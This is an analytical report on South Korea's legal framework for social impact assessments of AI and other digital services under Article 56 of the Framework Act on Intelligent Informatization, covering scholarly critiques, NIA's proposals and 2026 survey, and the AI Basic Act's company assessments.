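# Social Impact Assessments of Intelligent Information Services by Korea's National Information Society Agency

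## What Article 56 allows the government to assess

In South Korea, a social impact assessment of intelligent information services is a government study of how AI and related digital services affect society and daily life. Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (the Framework Act), Act No. 17344 of 9 June 2020, provides the legal basis. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Ministry) administers the Act and oversees the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that supports the government's digital and AI policy and has worked on methods for these assessments.

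NIA both studies and promotes digital services. 박 (2026) reported in *모든 AI 에이전트 한곳에...'AI 마켓플레이스' 열린다* that NIA and the Ministry were building a marketplace where buyers can compare and trade AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The government is investing 5.6 billion won over 2026 and 2027, with matching private investment, and planned to open the site before the end of 2026. NIA therefore has a stake in services whose effects it may later have to study.

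### What counts as an intelligent information service

Article 2 of the Framework Act defines an intelligent information service as one built on AI, data and related network technologies, so the term includes AI but is broader.

The 2020 Act rewrote the older Framework Act on National Informatization. According to *지능정보서비스 과의존 예방 및 해소 가이드라인*, a Korean guide for teachers on excessive use of phones and the internet, the new law replaced "internet and smartphone" with the broader term "intelligent information service" and softened "addiction" to "overdependence". The guide's contents page still has the old words in brackets after the new term.

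The term "intelligent information services" in Article 56 probably covers more than AI. In the English edition of the Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020), Articles 51 to 54 use the same term in dealing with overdependence, and it would be odd for it to include smartphones and the internet in Article 54 but only AI in Article 56. *A Study on Implementation Plan for AI Service Impact Assessment* (Shin, 2022), by an NIA researcher, also describes Article 56 as covering intelligent information services, with AI services among them. On this reading, a messaging app could qualify for assessment even if it has no AI.

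### The article clause by clause

Jonggu Jeong, of Seoul National University's Law Research Institute, wrote a detailed English account of Article 56. *Introduction of the First AI Impact Assessment and Future Tasks* (Jeong, 2022) presents the provision as the first AI impact assessment in any country's national legislation. The most useful passages on the wording of Article 56 are in the paper's published peer-review file, where Jeong rewrote the analysis after a reviewer complained that the first draft did little more than quote the provision.

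The state and local governments "may survey and assess" the effects of these services. The verb leaves the choice to them, and nothing obliges a ministry or a city to assess anything at any interval. The services that qualify are those whose use and spread have far-reaching effects on citizens' lives. That is a loose test. It comes with no minimum number of users and no level of risk, so the government body picks its own subjects. The study can then cover five headings:

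1. the safety and reliability of the services;
2. effects on information culture, such as the digital divide (the gap between people who can get and use digital services and people who cannot), privacy, and ethics;
3. effects on society and the economy, such as employment, labour, fair trade, industrial structure, and users' rights and interests;
4. effects on information security;
5. other effects on society, the economy, culture and daily life.

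The fifth heading makes the list open-ended. The Act has separate articles on much of what the other headings cover: the digital divide (Article 45), changes in employment (55), information protection (57), privacy by design (61), ethics (62) and users' rights (63). An assessment could therefore supply evidence for policies that the government already runs under the Act.

Safety and reliability are harder to define than the other items, and Jeong calls them the most important. Jeong argues that "safety" must mean something closer to industrial safety, because information security has its own heading. This is sound, since that fourth heading would otherwise be redundant. Jeong reads "reliability" as covering the whole governance of AI ethics and perhaps a human rights impact assessment. That argument is weaker, because ethics already appears under information culture, and including it under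 the first heading would raise the same problem of redundancy.

According to Jeong, the Minister of Science and ICT must disclose the results of any assessment the government conducts. The Minister can then recommend measures to government agencies and businesses, such as steps to make a service safer or more reliable. The government chooses whether to conduct an assessment, so the duty to disclose applies only when it does.

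NIA is not among these actors. Article 12 of the Framework Act establishes the agency, and Article 69 provides for delegating and entrusting authority. The Act's enforcement decree of 8 December 2020, also cited as Ministry of Science and ICT (2020), has an article on how NIA operates but none on social impact assessments or on entrusting them to anyone. NIA therefore seems to support the Ministry in these assessments rather than hold its own power to conduct them. Article 66 of the Act covers indicator surveys, so an NIA survey of AI's effects is not necessarily an Article 56 assessment.

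Jeong describes the 2020 wording of Article 56, and Parliament has since changed the surrounding law. The Digital Inclusion Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, combined parts of the Framework Act, including its rules on digital training and accessibility certification, with three other bills. Digital Today's report on the Ministry's announcement mentions no repeal, amendment or renumbering of Article 56, but a consolidated statute would be stronger evidence that the article is unchanged.

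### The technology impact assessment

Korea also has a similarly named technology impact assessment, which the government must carry out every year under a different statute, the Framework Act on Science and Technology. Shin describes it as a way to foresee a new technology's effects and side effects while the state is planning its research and development. Another public body, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), leads the work.

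Jeong distinguishes the technology impact assessment from the Article 56 assessment by what each one covers. The first predicts the effects of a technology's development, while the second concerns the use and spread of services. In Jeong's reading, a technology itself cannot be the target of a social impact assessment. Shin emphasizes timing and treats the Article 56 assessment as a kind of after-the-fact study, unlike the many Korean assessments that are meant to prevent risks. The two accounts are compatible, since a service has to exist before anyone can study its spread.

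In July 2026 the Ministry published a technology impact assessment of AI agents that a reader could easily mistake for a social impact assessment. The same Ministry is behind both assessments, and the report covers privacy, jobs and safety, which are all Article 56 subjects. According to 서울신문's *AI가 모든 것 해주는 시대, 어떻게 대응해야 할까* (2026), the report expected productivity gains but warned of privacy breaches, unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, changes to jobs and the spread of false information. It proposed a system of accountability, work on safety, more lifelong education and better conditions for people and AI to work together.

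AI agents also fit Jeong's distinction less neatly than most technologies would. The Ministry and NIA had announced their marketplace for agents less than a month before the report came out, so agents were already being brought to market while their future as a technology was still uncertain. Once enough people use them, Article 56 would let the government study the same concerns again with evidence from actual use.

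### Was it the first AI impact assessment law?

In the article's abstract, Jeong calls South Korea the first country to introduce an AI impact assessment in national legislation. In the review file, Jeong makes the narrower claim that Article 56 is the world's first such law in the style of NEPA, the US National Environmental Policy Act, which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects.

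Article 56 had few counterparts in 2020. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 Senate bill, would have made companies assess their automated decision systems, but it failed. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft in 2021. Canada is harder to reconcile with Jeong's claim, because its government requires an algorithmic impact assessment of the automated systems it uses for administrative decisions. But Jeong's claim is about legislation, and Shin describes the Canadian rule as a government directive.

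Korean officials had already looked into AI's effects before Article 56 provided a new statutory basis for official studies in 2020. 기술영향평가위원회's *인공지능 자료집* (2015) is a source book on AI for that year's first meeting of the technology impact assessment committee.

A more serious problem is that the Act's vocabulary contradicts Jeong's statement that Article 56 "only targets artificial intelligence". If "intelligent information service" covers phones and the internet, the article is a general provision on digital services under which a government can choose to assess AI. This also weakens the claim that Korea had the first law about AI impact assessment, though it may have been the first country with a statute that allows an assessment this broad to cover AI.

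Jeong considers the social impact assessment less effective than the environmental impact assessment, because its results lead only to recommendations, whereas policy has to take account of the results of the environmental one. No permit depends on an Article 56 assessment either, whereas Shin's classification of Korean assessments puts environmental assessment in a regulatory type, whose results affect whether a project gets its permit or licence.

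Jeong also sees an advantage in this arrangement, since recommendations could let the Minister manage a service's risks continuously rather than only feed results into policy. This is possible, and the Minister can address businesses directly. But a recommendation gives the Minister less control than a required permit would, because a business can decline it.

### Jeong's five limitations

Jeong's first objection is that Korea introduced the assessment only in the public sector. Only the public sector carries it out, but Article 56 does not limit it to public services, and the Minister can address recommendations to businesses. The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, has since added a provision for companies. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, they "must endeavor" to assess high-impact AI in advance.

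Jeong also worries about government control of the process because officials might use it to overregulate, and therefore wants the assessing body to have independence, objectivity and expertise. Since NIA is building a marketplace for AI agents, it seems at least as reasonable to worry that the agency may assess services too leniently when it wants them to succeed.

The assessments are also voluntary, and the text is unambiguous on this point. One of Jeong's reviewers pointed to the European draft, which would have made assessment of high-risk AI systems compulsory. Jeong replied that the European procedure tests the technology itself, much as a safety certificate does, rather than what happens when people use it, but accepted that a future Korean bill should take the compulsory element into account.

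Of Jeong's objections, the claim that the assessment is limited to society is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. In the review file, Jeong credits the same article with covering the environment through its open-ended fifth heading, and says no earlier type of AI impact assessment had handled the environment adequately. The objection seems closer to the truth, because none of the five headings mentions the environment. An assessor could include the energy use of a large AI system as an effect on the economy or on daily life, but the text does not require it. The assessment still covers individuals, since privacy and users' rights are both on the list.

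Jeong's call to settle how Article 56 assessments relate to other impact assessments has become more pressing since 2022. Shin lists ten main kinds in Korea, including one for effects on employment, which Article 56 also covers. Public institutions separately have to consider a personal information impact assessment, which applies, for example, when they hold files on a million people or more. The Digital Inclusion Act has added a digital inclusion impact assessment. Digital Today reported that under this assessment, public bodies check for discrimination and gaps in access before they introduce a new intelligent information service, and the Minister can run individual assessments where necessary. A large AI system in the welfare service could fall under both the personal information and digital inclusion assessments and then be studied under Article 56, so privacy and the digital divide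 would be examined twice.

The remaining objection is that the details are incomplete, and the 2020 decree supports it. The decree has nine articles on accessibility certification, which cover even the fees and the period of validity, but none on social impact assessments.

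## How an NIA researcher proposed to carry out the assessments

Article 56 specifies who may carry out an assessment, what they may assess and under which headings. In 2022 Shin, then head of NIA's AI future strategy centre, pointed out that it omits most of the procedure: how to set the scope of a study, carry it out, analyse and publish the results, and consult the public. Shin reviewed other impact assessments in Korea and abroad and used them to draw up a plan. It was published in an academic journal as one researcher's proposal, and neither NIA nor the Ministry appears to have adopted it as an official method.

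The article mentions publishing the results, but ambiguously. Soonduck Yoo, a business professor at Hansei University, quotes the Korean text in *A Study on Analysis Criteria for AI Service Impact Assessment* (2023). In that version, one sentence covers both disclosing results and recommending measures, and it ends with a single "may". Jeong reads disclosure as a duty, but the sentence could also mean that the Minister can choose whether to disclose.

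Several ministries had already announced an impact assessment under Article 56 in *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*, a strategy for trustworthy AI that they issued jointly in May 2021. Officials would assess AI for safety, transparency and other elements of trustworthiness, and then recommend technical and managerial measures.

### Choosing what to assess

Shin proposed that the government choose services to assess at regular intervals, after hearing from interested parties. The candidates would be new services that are likely to have a large effect on daily life, and services that attract a lot of public interest.

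Novelty is an awkward criterion under Article 56, which concerns services that already have far-reaching effects, because a new service usually has few users. Public interest can also lead assessors to choose a service that disappears before they can study it. The 2021 strategy describes Iruda, a chatbot that the Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 and withdrew about a month later, after a public row over privacy, bias and users' sexual harassment of the bot. Iruda was new and widely discussed, but a yearly round of assessments would probably have come too late to study it.

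Shin acknowledges that if the government assesses a particular service each year, it will still need a way to rank the candidates. In a guide covered by the same review, the Dutch organisation ECP asks companies whether their AI enters a new area of society, acts with a high degree of autonomy, uses sensitive personal data, or makes decisions with serious or legal consequences for people. The answers help a company decide whether it needs an impact assessment. Similar questions would give Korean officials a firmer basis for choosing than novelty and public attention, but Shin does not include them in the selection criteria.

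### Who would do the work, and how

Shin recommends both quantitative and qualitative methods, but divides the work between them oddly. The quantitative part would concentrate on AI's positive effects, using national statistics and case studies to find where policy could get more out of the technology. The qualitative part would concentrate on social problems and identify the legal changes needed to manage them. Taken literally, this would measure AI's benefits but only describe its harms, even though many harms can also be measured, such as a gap between the pass rates of men and women in automated screening.

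The assessments would also need a specialist body to decide the subject and scope of each study and then investigate. Shin does not say whether NIA should be that body. The government did not settle the matter in 2021 either. The chart of responsibilities in the strategy's summary includes NIA but does not list impact assessment as a task.

Shin wants companies to take part in governing the assessments, to make them more precise and effective. Their cooperation matters in practice because Article 56, as Yoo quotes it, gives assessors no power to demand records, and the provider of a service often has the only good data on it. But companies would then be helping to run studies of their own products, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Jeong wants the assessing body to have. Shin also treats forums for gathering citizens' views as essential, but does not say how the organisers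 would choose participants or how much weight their views would carry.

### Improving policy or deciding permits

Shin contrasts regulatory impact assessments, on which permits and licences depend, with "normative" ones, which officials use to improve policy. The normative type includes assessments of effects on gender equality and employment.

Shin prefers normative assessments for AI because their purpose is to improve policy, not to decide permits. This reasoning is partly circular, since Article 56 involves no permit decisions. A stronger argument is that regulatory assessments, which achieve their aims because sanctions back them, are expensive for society and can keep new firms out of a market. Normative assessments make it easier to spread the values behind them, but Shin concedes that their practical effect is doubtful.

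Under Article 56, assessments are voluntary and their recommendations are non-binding, two problems that Parliament could address separately. Shin puts the technology impact assessment in the same normative type, although it is compulsory. Parliament could likewise require the Ministry to assess important services without giving it the power to block them. Shin does not discuss this option.

A British example in the same review suggests that making an assessment a condition of access to data could also give it some force. Companies need no licence to develop AI, but the National Health Service announced a trial in which any company that wants to use data from its national medical imaging platform for this must first complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the possible effects of an automated system.

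### The three stages

Shin's first stage would extend an AI index, a set of statistics on the state of AI in a country. It would be modelled on Stanford University's AI Index, which has some 120 indicators in five fields and draws on outside experts, such as LinkedIn's on jobs and McKinsey's on industry. The Korean version would measure national AI capacity and add indicators of AI's effects on employment, labour and the economy. Researchers would still have to find these extra indicators and define how to measure them.

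This is a practical place to start because some of the data already exist. Shin cites figures showing that only 2.5% of Korean companies had adopted AI and that 40.5% of the public trusted the technology. But these figures describe AI nationally, not the effects of any particular service. If employment falls while AI adoption rises, an index cannot show that one caused the other. The first stage therefore looks more like an indicator survey under Article 66 than a study of a service under Article 56.

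In the second stage, assessors would examine individual services during design and development. They would check privacy protection and cyber resilience, which means being able to detect and respond to security incidents on the assumption that some will happen. They would mainly assess public institutions' AI services, and private companies would be encouraged to take part through incentives, which Shin does not specify. The 2021 strategy had considered incentives for a separate voluntary AI certification scheme, including preference in public purchasing, and these could also be used here.

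Shin presents the second stage as an assessment of safety, but its checks mostly concern information security and privacy, which Article 56 lists separately. They would not cover dangerous advice from a medical system that keeps its data secure. If Jeong is right that "safety" in the article means something like industrial safety, this stage misses much of it.

The third stage adds reliability, by which Shin means ethics, users' interests and similar matters. Its tools are algorithmic impact assessments and "ethics by design", which means building ethical requirements into a service from the start. Findings from before a service is introduced would become indicators in the later assessment of policy, and the results would feed back into the government's AI policy. Shin lists how to measure an ethical dilemma as an unsolved problem. Shin leaves trustworthiness until last, whereas the ministries'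 2021 plan was to begin with it.

The paper's abstract divides the work differently from the body. In the abstract, the second stage develops a system for all five headings of Article 56, and the third works out detailed indicators and policy feedback. An agency following the abstract would therefore examine daily life in the second stage, while one following the body would check only security and privacy. This makes the proposal ambiguous as a guide for officials, and neither version includes dates or a budget.

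### Before or after a service is in use

Although Shin treats the Article 56 assessment as an after-the-fact study, the second and third stages both include assessment before a service is introduced. At that point assessors can only predict the service's effects, but there is still time to change its design. Once people are using it, assessors can observe what happened, and the authorities can protect consumers and establish who is responsible for any harm. Shin suggests repeatedly assessing services that continue to learn after launch, since they may no longer behave as they did when they passed their first check.

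The legal basis is a difficulty because Article 56 covers the use and spread of services, and a service still in development has neither. Public institutions can review their own systems before launch without relying on the article. For private services, the government would need the companies' consent or another law. Shin says the later stages need new institutional arrangements but does not say whether Parliament would have to amend the Act.

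Assessment in advance could also conflict with Shin's preference for the normative type. Shin lists certification and permits, along with guidelines, as ways to carry it out. If a service needed a permit before launch, the assessment would become regulatory and have the drawbacks that Shin wants to avoid.

Yoo distinguishes impact evaluation, which deals with results and wider effects, from process evaluation, which deals with planning and execution. An impact evaluation can take place before or after the event, so the timing of Shin's second stage does not rule it out as one. Its content is more of a problem, because a check on privacy functions and cyber resilience can establish whether a service has certain safeguards but provides little evidence of how the service will affect society.

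Shin (2024), in *Case Study on Artificial Intelligence and Risk Management*, examined a US Defense Department toolkit that covers an AI system from initial planning to retirement, and concluded that developers and operators need to monitor risk at every stage of their work. The paper's other case is an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses machine learning to find reports of harm on a news platform that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day.

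A similar monitor for Korean news could help officials choose services for Article 56 studies, although it would detect only the harms journalists report. Shin does not make this connection, and the 2024 paper does not discuss Article 56.

### Yoo's 21 factors

Yoo's other proposal from 2023, in *Research on the evaluation model for the impact of AI services*, is closer to a checklist than a work plan. It sorts the effects of AI services into five categories: ethics, safety and reliability, compliance with the law, user rights, and environmental friendliness. It lists 21 factors across these categories. Ten of them, including privacy and accountability, come from ethics work at another public research body, the Korea Information Society Development Institute. The rest include accuracy and explainability, meaning that people can understand how a service reached its result. An assessor would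 pick the relevant factors and develop a measure for each.

Yoo links the categories to Article 56, but some of them match it poorly. Yoo puts employment, labour and fair trade under user rights, although none of the 21 factors concerns jobs or competition. An assessor could complete the list without learning whether a service had put anyone out of work. Shin would start measuring this in the first stage.

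Yoo defines the environmental category in terms of energy use and waste, but none of the 21 factors measures either. The factors chosen for the category include diversity, transparency and openness. This weakens what looks like an improvement on Article 56. Accountability, safety and transparency each count under all five categories, so an assessor who added up scores could penalise one fault several times. Yoo accepts that some factors may be redundant and that the model needs more input from experts. The model has no finished measures yet, so nobody could use it as it stands.

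NIA does not appear to have commissioned the model. Yoo credits the Hansei University Research Fund. Yoo may have worked on the subject for NIA earlier, because Yoo's paper on analysis criteria cites a 2022 study, also by Yoo, on evaluating the impact of AI services. The publisher is listed as "National information society", which is probably NIA, but that would not make the 2023 model an NIA method. Shin's 2024 paper cites the model, but only to support a general description of what AI is.

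### An illustration: assessing an AI hiring tool

The following example is hypothetical, and its indicators are neither Shin's nor Yoo's. Suppose that many Korean employers use an AI tool that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. The tool would plausibly qualify for assessment under Shin's criteria, since it is fairly new and affects people's livelihoods. According to the 2021 strategy, Amazon abandoned a similar AI recruitment system in 2018 because it recommended mostly men for technical jobs.

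| Heading in Article 56 | Possible indicator | Possible data source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Share of identical applications that get a different recommendation when resubmitted | The assessor's own tests |
| Information culture | Share of disabled and older applicants who fail to complete the online process, compared with other applicants | The provider's usage records and a survey of applicants |
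| Society and the economy | Women's recommendation rate divided by men's | Employers' recruitment records |
| Information security | Time the provider takes to detect and contain a breach of applicants' data | The provider's incident records and a simulated attack |
| Other effects on daily life | Time and money that job seekers spend preparing for AI screening | A survey of job seekers |

The third row shows how much work one indicator can involve. Suppose the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The gap does not prove that the tool discriminates, because the applicants may differ in experience or qualifications. The assessor would have to compare similar applicants, and would also want to know whom the same employers chose before they adopted the tool. If the ratio was already 0.5, the tool may only have preserved an existing disparity. If it was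 0.9, the tool is much more likely to have contributed to the gap, although the employers may have changed other parts of their recruitment at the same time.

Employers and the provider hold most of these records. If they refused to cooperate, the assessor would have little evidence beyond its own tests and the surveys.

The phrase "users' interests", which appears in both Article 56 and Shin's third stage, is also a problem in this example, because the employer is the user of the hiring tool and the applicant is only subject to it. Chang Yeo-kyung, a director of a Korean institute for digital rights, describes people who go through AI hiring as "affected persons" with rights of their own in an interview with 김성이 (2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*. Chang argues that a human rights impact assessment needs their democratic participation to be effective. For an Article 56 study, that would mean inviting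 both rejected applicants and the companies that bought the tool to Shin's citizen forums.

If the study found that the tool had caused the gap, the Minister could recommend that the provider correct the tool and that employers stop relying on its scores until then.

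## What has been assessed and how the results were used

Korean-language web searches for social impact assessments of AI or intelligent information services found no published assessment under Article 56. One may still exist, because the searches did not cover NIA's and the Ministry's own archives, and a government body could have kept a study internal. The closest known examples are a 2023 review of digital issues and the AI social impact survey that NIA is running in 2026, but neither is clearly an Article 56 assessment.

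### What the government planned in 2020 and 2021

The Framework Act came into force on 10 December 2020. Two weeks later the ministries took a plan for AI legislation, *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), to an interministerial meeting for approval. The plan listed 30 tasks, each with a responsible ministry and a date, and none was an Article 56 assessment. The text was marked as subject to change at the meeting, but in May 2021 the ministries still described the roadmap as a list of 30 tasks.

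The ministries were already worried about the effects that Article 56 covers, including biased algorithms, unequal access to AI and job losses. Their evidence on jobs came from forecasts, such as one by the consultancy PwC that about 7 million jobs would disappear and 7.2 million would appear between 2017 and 2037. In response, they planned wider employment insurance and protection for platform workers, who get their work through apps and websites. A study of how AI was affecting Korean jobs would have helped with both measures.

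They may have left Article 56 out because the roadmap mainly listed laws to write or amend, and the article was already law. This only partly explains the omission, since the ministries also planned four improvements to how existing schemes operated.

The May 2021 strategy for trustworthy AI gave Article 56 a much larger place, with the ministries promising to implement it through regular assessments. They would start with public services that affect many people, such as intelligent transport systems and automated administrative decisions. After evaluating these pilots, they would extend the assessments to private services. The work was scheduled for 2021 to 2025, starting with developing indicators and a way to classify risks. The ministries also planned to inform the assessments by surveying how far each industry had adopted AI and who its main users were.

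In the ministries' example of how the classification might work, assessors would put a service's negative effects into one of four grades, from minimal to large, according to whether people could recover from them and how long they lasted. A higher grade would bring stronger demands for transparency, explainability and monitoring, but under Article 56 these would only be recommendations. Canada also uses four levels for its government's automated decisions, but there the level determines which requirements a department has to meet.

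The two criteria leave out how many people a service harms and how likely the harm is. A traffic system that once delayed a million commuters by ten minutes would get the same grade as one that delayed a single driver. The ministries offered the scheme only as an illustration, and finished indicators might have corrected this omission.

The strategy also dealt with one of the overlaps that later worried Jeong. The ministries noted that the existing personal information impact assessment would cover effects on personal data, so an Article 56 study could have used those results instead of examining the same database again.

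### What followed the 2021 strategy

In October 2022, seventeen months into the timetable, Shin wrote that Article 56 provided a legal basis but that the government still needed concrete plans and policies. Shin said the priorities and the process urgently needed to be settled. This is fairly strong evidence of delay, because Shin worked at NIA and would probably have known about any pilot that was under way.

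There is no public evidence that the pilots in transport and administration took place, or that the government extended the assessments to private services by 2025. Without a published study, it is impossible to tell whether any findings influenced policy. There is also no known case of the Minister using Article 56 to recommend measures to a business.

The technology impact assessment has a much better record, including the July 2026 report on AI agents that 서울신문 covered, probably in large part because it is compulsory and has a lead body. It is also easier in one respect, since experts can forecast a technology's effects without data from a service's provider.

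### The 2023 survey behind the Digital Bill of Rights

In September 2023 the government announced the Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of 28 articles on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and international cooperation in a digital society. Three months later the Ministry published a guide to it, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), which included the results of a "diagnosis" of the country's response to digital change. The diagnosis combined an analysis of current issues with a public opinion survey.

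The Minister's foreword and the opening chapter do not name the body that ran the survey or cite Article 56. NIA had helped prepare the Bill of Rights. Before a consultation meeting in July 2023, it and two other research bodies had reviewed foreign digital rules and research on long-term trends. This makes it plausible that NIA contributed to the survey, but it is not evidence that NIA ran it.

The diagnosis also had a different purpose from an Article 56 assessment. In the foreword, the Minister describes it as a check on how the whole government was responding to digital issues and how the public saw them. An opinion survey of this kind can show that people fear losing their jobs to AI, but researchers need employment data to find out whether people are actually losing them.

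The diagnosis's influence on policy is hard to trace. It used the Bill of Rights as its framework, so the Bill was almost certainly not based on it. The Ministry also said that the guide did not commit any ministry to a position on the issues, and that legal changes would come after research and public discussion.

The guide reports that 62.3% of the public chose a "digital shared prosperity society" as the best future for Korea. This figure comes not from the diagnosis but from a separate project on long-term trends, which several academic societies had worked on since 2021. The researchers described four possible futures, based on whether society pursues innovation or stability and whether many people or only a few enjoy the benefits.

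The most popular option combined innovation, a dynamic economy and redistribution. Another 27.4% chose a safer and more equal society with slower change. The remaining two futures, which drew about 10% between them, were a society of entrenched interests and one in which the winners take everything, so the result is unsurprising. It shows that most people would like both growth and fairness, but not how any digital service had affected them.

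### NIA's AI policy centre

In 2026, NIA gained a standing role in measuring AI's effects under a different law, the AI Basic Act. 한 (2026) reported in *[현장] AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범* that the government had designated NIA as its AI policy centre on 29 April, under Article 11 of the Act. The centre opened in Seoul on 30 June with 59 staff, who work on policy development, AI's effects, AI trends, and law.

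The staff who study AI's effects will cover the economy, employment, industry, safety and inclusion. They plan to measure its effects on each with empirical data, repeat the measurements over time and combine them with surveys of public opinion. They also intend to develop standards and indicators for these measurements, which the ministries had planned to start developing in 2021.

This is close to the first stage of Shin's proposal, and the centre will supply Korean data to Stanford's AI Index, the model for that stage. The centre's five fields also match much of Article 56, but privacy and information security, which the article lists, do not have their own fields. The centre could include them under safety.

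The centre's other duties give it an interest in the results. According to 한, it will help to write the national AI plan, design projects that bring AI into public services and estimate their budgets. At the opening, a vice minister and the head of NIA both presented the centre as a way to make Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The centre could get evidence of harm to policymakers quickly, but that evidence might also reflect badly on projects it had helped to design. Publishing the data and methods would let outsiders check whether the centre's interest had affected the findings.

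### The 2026 AI social impact survey

NIA's AI social impact survey is meant to examine how AI affects jobs and daily life. Most public information about its design comes from a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026, where Kim Sun-min, a Rebuilding Korea Party lawmaker, criticised the survey.

NIA originally planned to survey workers but dropped them from the final design, leaving executives and personnel managers at 500 companies, as 이 (2026) reported in *AI 사회적 영향 조사에 노동자 배제…정부 "거버넌스 구축"*. Only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialised in effects on employment. Kim objected that NIA was studying jobs without asking the people who do them, and that workers had no part in preparing the questions. Eom Yeol, who heads the Ministry's AI policy office, replied that the Ministry would hold a meeting in December to widen labour groups' participation and would set up a governance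 system for the work.

The reply makes little difference to the 2026 survey because NIA was also due to publish the results in December. A meeting that month could hardly add workers to the sample unless NIA delayed publication, but it could still affect how NIA interprets the results and designs the next round. As of early December 2026, no news outlets had reported the results.

Accounts of the audit differ slightly on who is being surveyed. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서⋯노동자는 뺐다*, describes a survey of executives and personnel managers, while 이 writes only that these groups were included. The difference matters because personnel managers are a poor source on how AI affects people at home, at school or in hospital. Unless NIA is also questioning the public, the survey covers much less of daily life than its purpose suggests.

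Kim's point about the expert reviewers is weaker than the one about workers. If the survey covers the policy centre's five fields equally, one employment specialist in seven reviewers is only slightly below a fair share. But an employment specialist can't replace a worker or a union representative, who might notice that a question doesn't reflect how people use AI at work.

Kim also criticised the budget. The government proposed 430 million won for the survey in 2027, 14% less than in 2026. The AI agent marketplace that NIA is helping to build gets more than six times that amount in public money each year. A separate survey of workers would cost extra, so the proposed cut makes it harder for the Ministry to offer labour groups more than a chance to comment.

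Kim more broadly demanded that the Ministry take charge of the whole process, from collecting data to changing policy and checking that the changes were made. This addresses a gap, because much of what the survey might find would be for other ministries to act on. For example, Shin lists the labour ministry's separate assessment of how government policies affect employment. If NIA found that companies using AI were hiring fewer young people, somebody would have to take that finding to the labour ministry and follow up on it.

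### What a survey of managers can show about jobs

Personnel managers are a good source on some effects. They know how many people the company employs, which posts it has stopped filling, what training it offers and which plans staff have not heard about. If a company decides not to replace three retiring translators, a survey of its remaining employees could easily miss the lost jobs.

Managers are less reliable on what work is like for employees. Besides job cuts, 최 mentions that AI could reorganise jobs and be used to monitor workers. A manager can report that the company has installed monitoring software, but workers know better whether it makes them afraid to take a break. Managers may also be unaware of AI tools that employees use without permission.

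Some managers also have reasons to distort their answers. A company in a dispute with its union might avoid attributing redundancies to AI, while one that wants to look modern might exaggerate how much work its software does. Asking workers at the same companies would help NIA detect both problems.

Adding current employees would still leave out people who have already lost their jobs and applicants nobody hired. To find them, NIA would need other evidence, such as employment insurance records or a household survey. Freelancers could also be missing from both groups, even though companies can cut their work without dismissing anyone.

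The share of companies that cut staff also doesn't show what share of jobs was lost. For example, if 50 of the 500 companies reported cutting staff because of AI, that would be 10% of companies, but if those 50 were the largest, they might employ half of all the workers in the sample. To draw conclusions about employment, NIA would need to weight the answers by company size and know how many jobs each company had cut.

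If the 500 companies were a simple random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which is adequate for a national estimate. If the sample were split equally between ten industries, each would have only 50 companies and a margin of about 14 points. NIA could then detect only large differences between industries such as banking and manufacturing. Neither 이 nor 최 describes how NIA chose the companies, so the real margins could be larger or smaller.

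Even accurate answers would not prove that AI had caused a change. Researchers could get better evidence of the cause by following companies over several years and comparing those that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. The policy centre's plan to repeat its measurements would make this possible. But if NIA adds workers to the survey in 2027, it will have no worker answers from 2026 for comparison, and AI may already have changed many of their jobs by then.

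### The legal basis of the 2026 survey

Kim said at the audit that the law had assigned responsibility for this work, but neither 이 nor 최 names the law. The AI Basic Act is a more likely basis than Article 56. NIA's role as policy centre under Article 11 of the AI Basic Act includes analysing the social, economic and cultural effects of AI, and 한's account of the centre does not mention Article 56. The survey also appears to study AI across the economy, whereas Article 56 empowers the state and local governments to assess particular kinds of service.

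That does not rule out Article 56, which allows the state to survey effects on employment. The Ministry could have asked NIA to do the work. Article 66 of the Framework Act, which covers indicator surveys, is another possibility, and a single survey could serve more than one law.

If this is an Article 56 assessment, the Minister can follow it with recommendations to businesses. If it rests only on the provision for a policy centre, the results do not give the Minister that power, but the Ministry could still use them to choose a service for a full Article 56 study. For instance, if many of the 500 companies report using AI to screen job applicants, hiring tools would be an obvious candidate.

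## The company-run impact assessment in the AI Basic Act

Article 35 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI, which may include hiring software. These businesses "must endeavor" to assess the effects on people's basic rights before offering the product or service. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. A company that ignores the duty faces neither a corrective order nor a fine.

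The Act lists ten areas in which AI can count as high-impact. They include hiring and loan decisions, healthcare, transport, energy, the assessment of schoolchildren, and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. The government can add others by decree.

### What an assessment contains

The Ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) explained the procedure in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), their guidelines on AI impact assessment. They quote the Act's enforcement decree, then still a draft, under which an assessment has to cover:

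1. the people or groups whose life, physical safety or basic rights the product could affect;
2. the types of basic rights involved;
3. the social and economic effects on those rights, and how far they extend;
4. how people use the AI;
5. the indicators and the method behind the results;
6. ways to prevent or reduce the risks and make good any losses;
7. the results and, if the product needs improvement, a plan for carrying it out.

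The company first describes the service, including whether people can refuse it or contest a result. It then examines how the system collects data, analyses it and reaches decisions, and writes scenarios in which one of these steps harms somebody. It can include unlikely scenarios because the assessors remove them later. For each scenario, the assessors name the people and rights affected, grade the size, duration and likelihood of the effect on four-point scales, and note the safeguards already in place.

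In one worked example, a hospital system trained on biased records factors homelessness into how urgent a case is, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage gets treatment too late. The Ministry grades the effect on the right to life as very large and its likelihood as medium. Including likelihood improves on the grading scheme that the ministries sketched for Article 56 in 2021. But the guidelines don't explain how to combine the three grades or set a level of risk at which a company should hold a product back.

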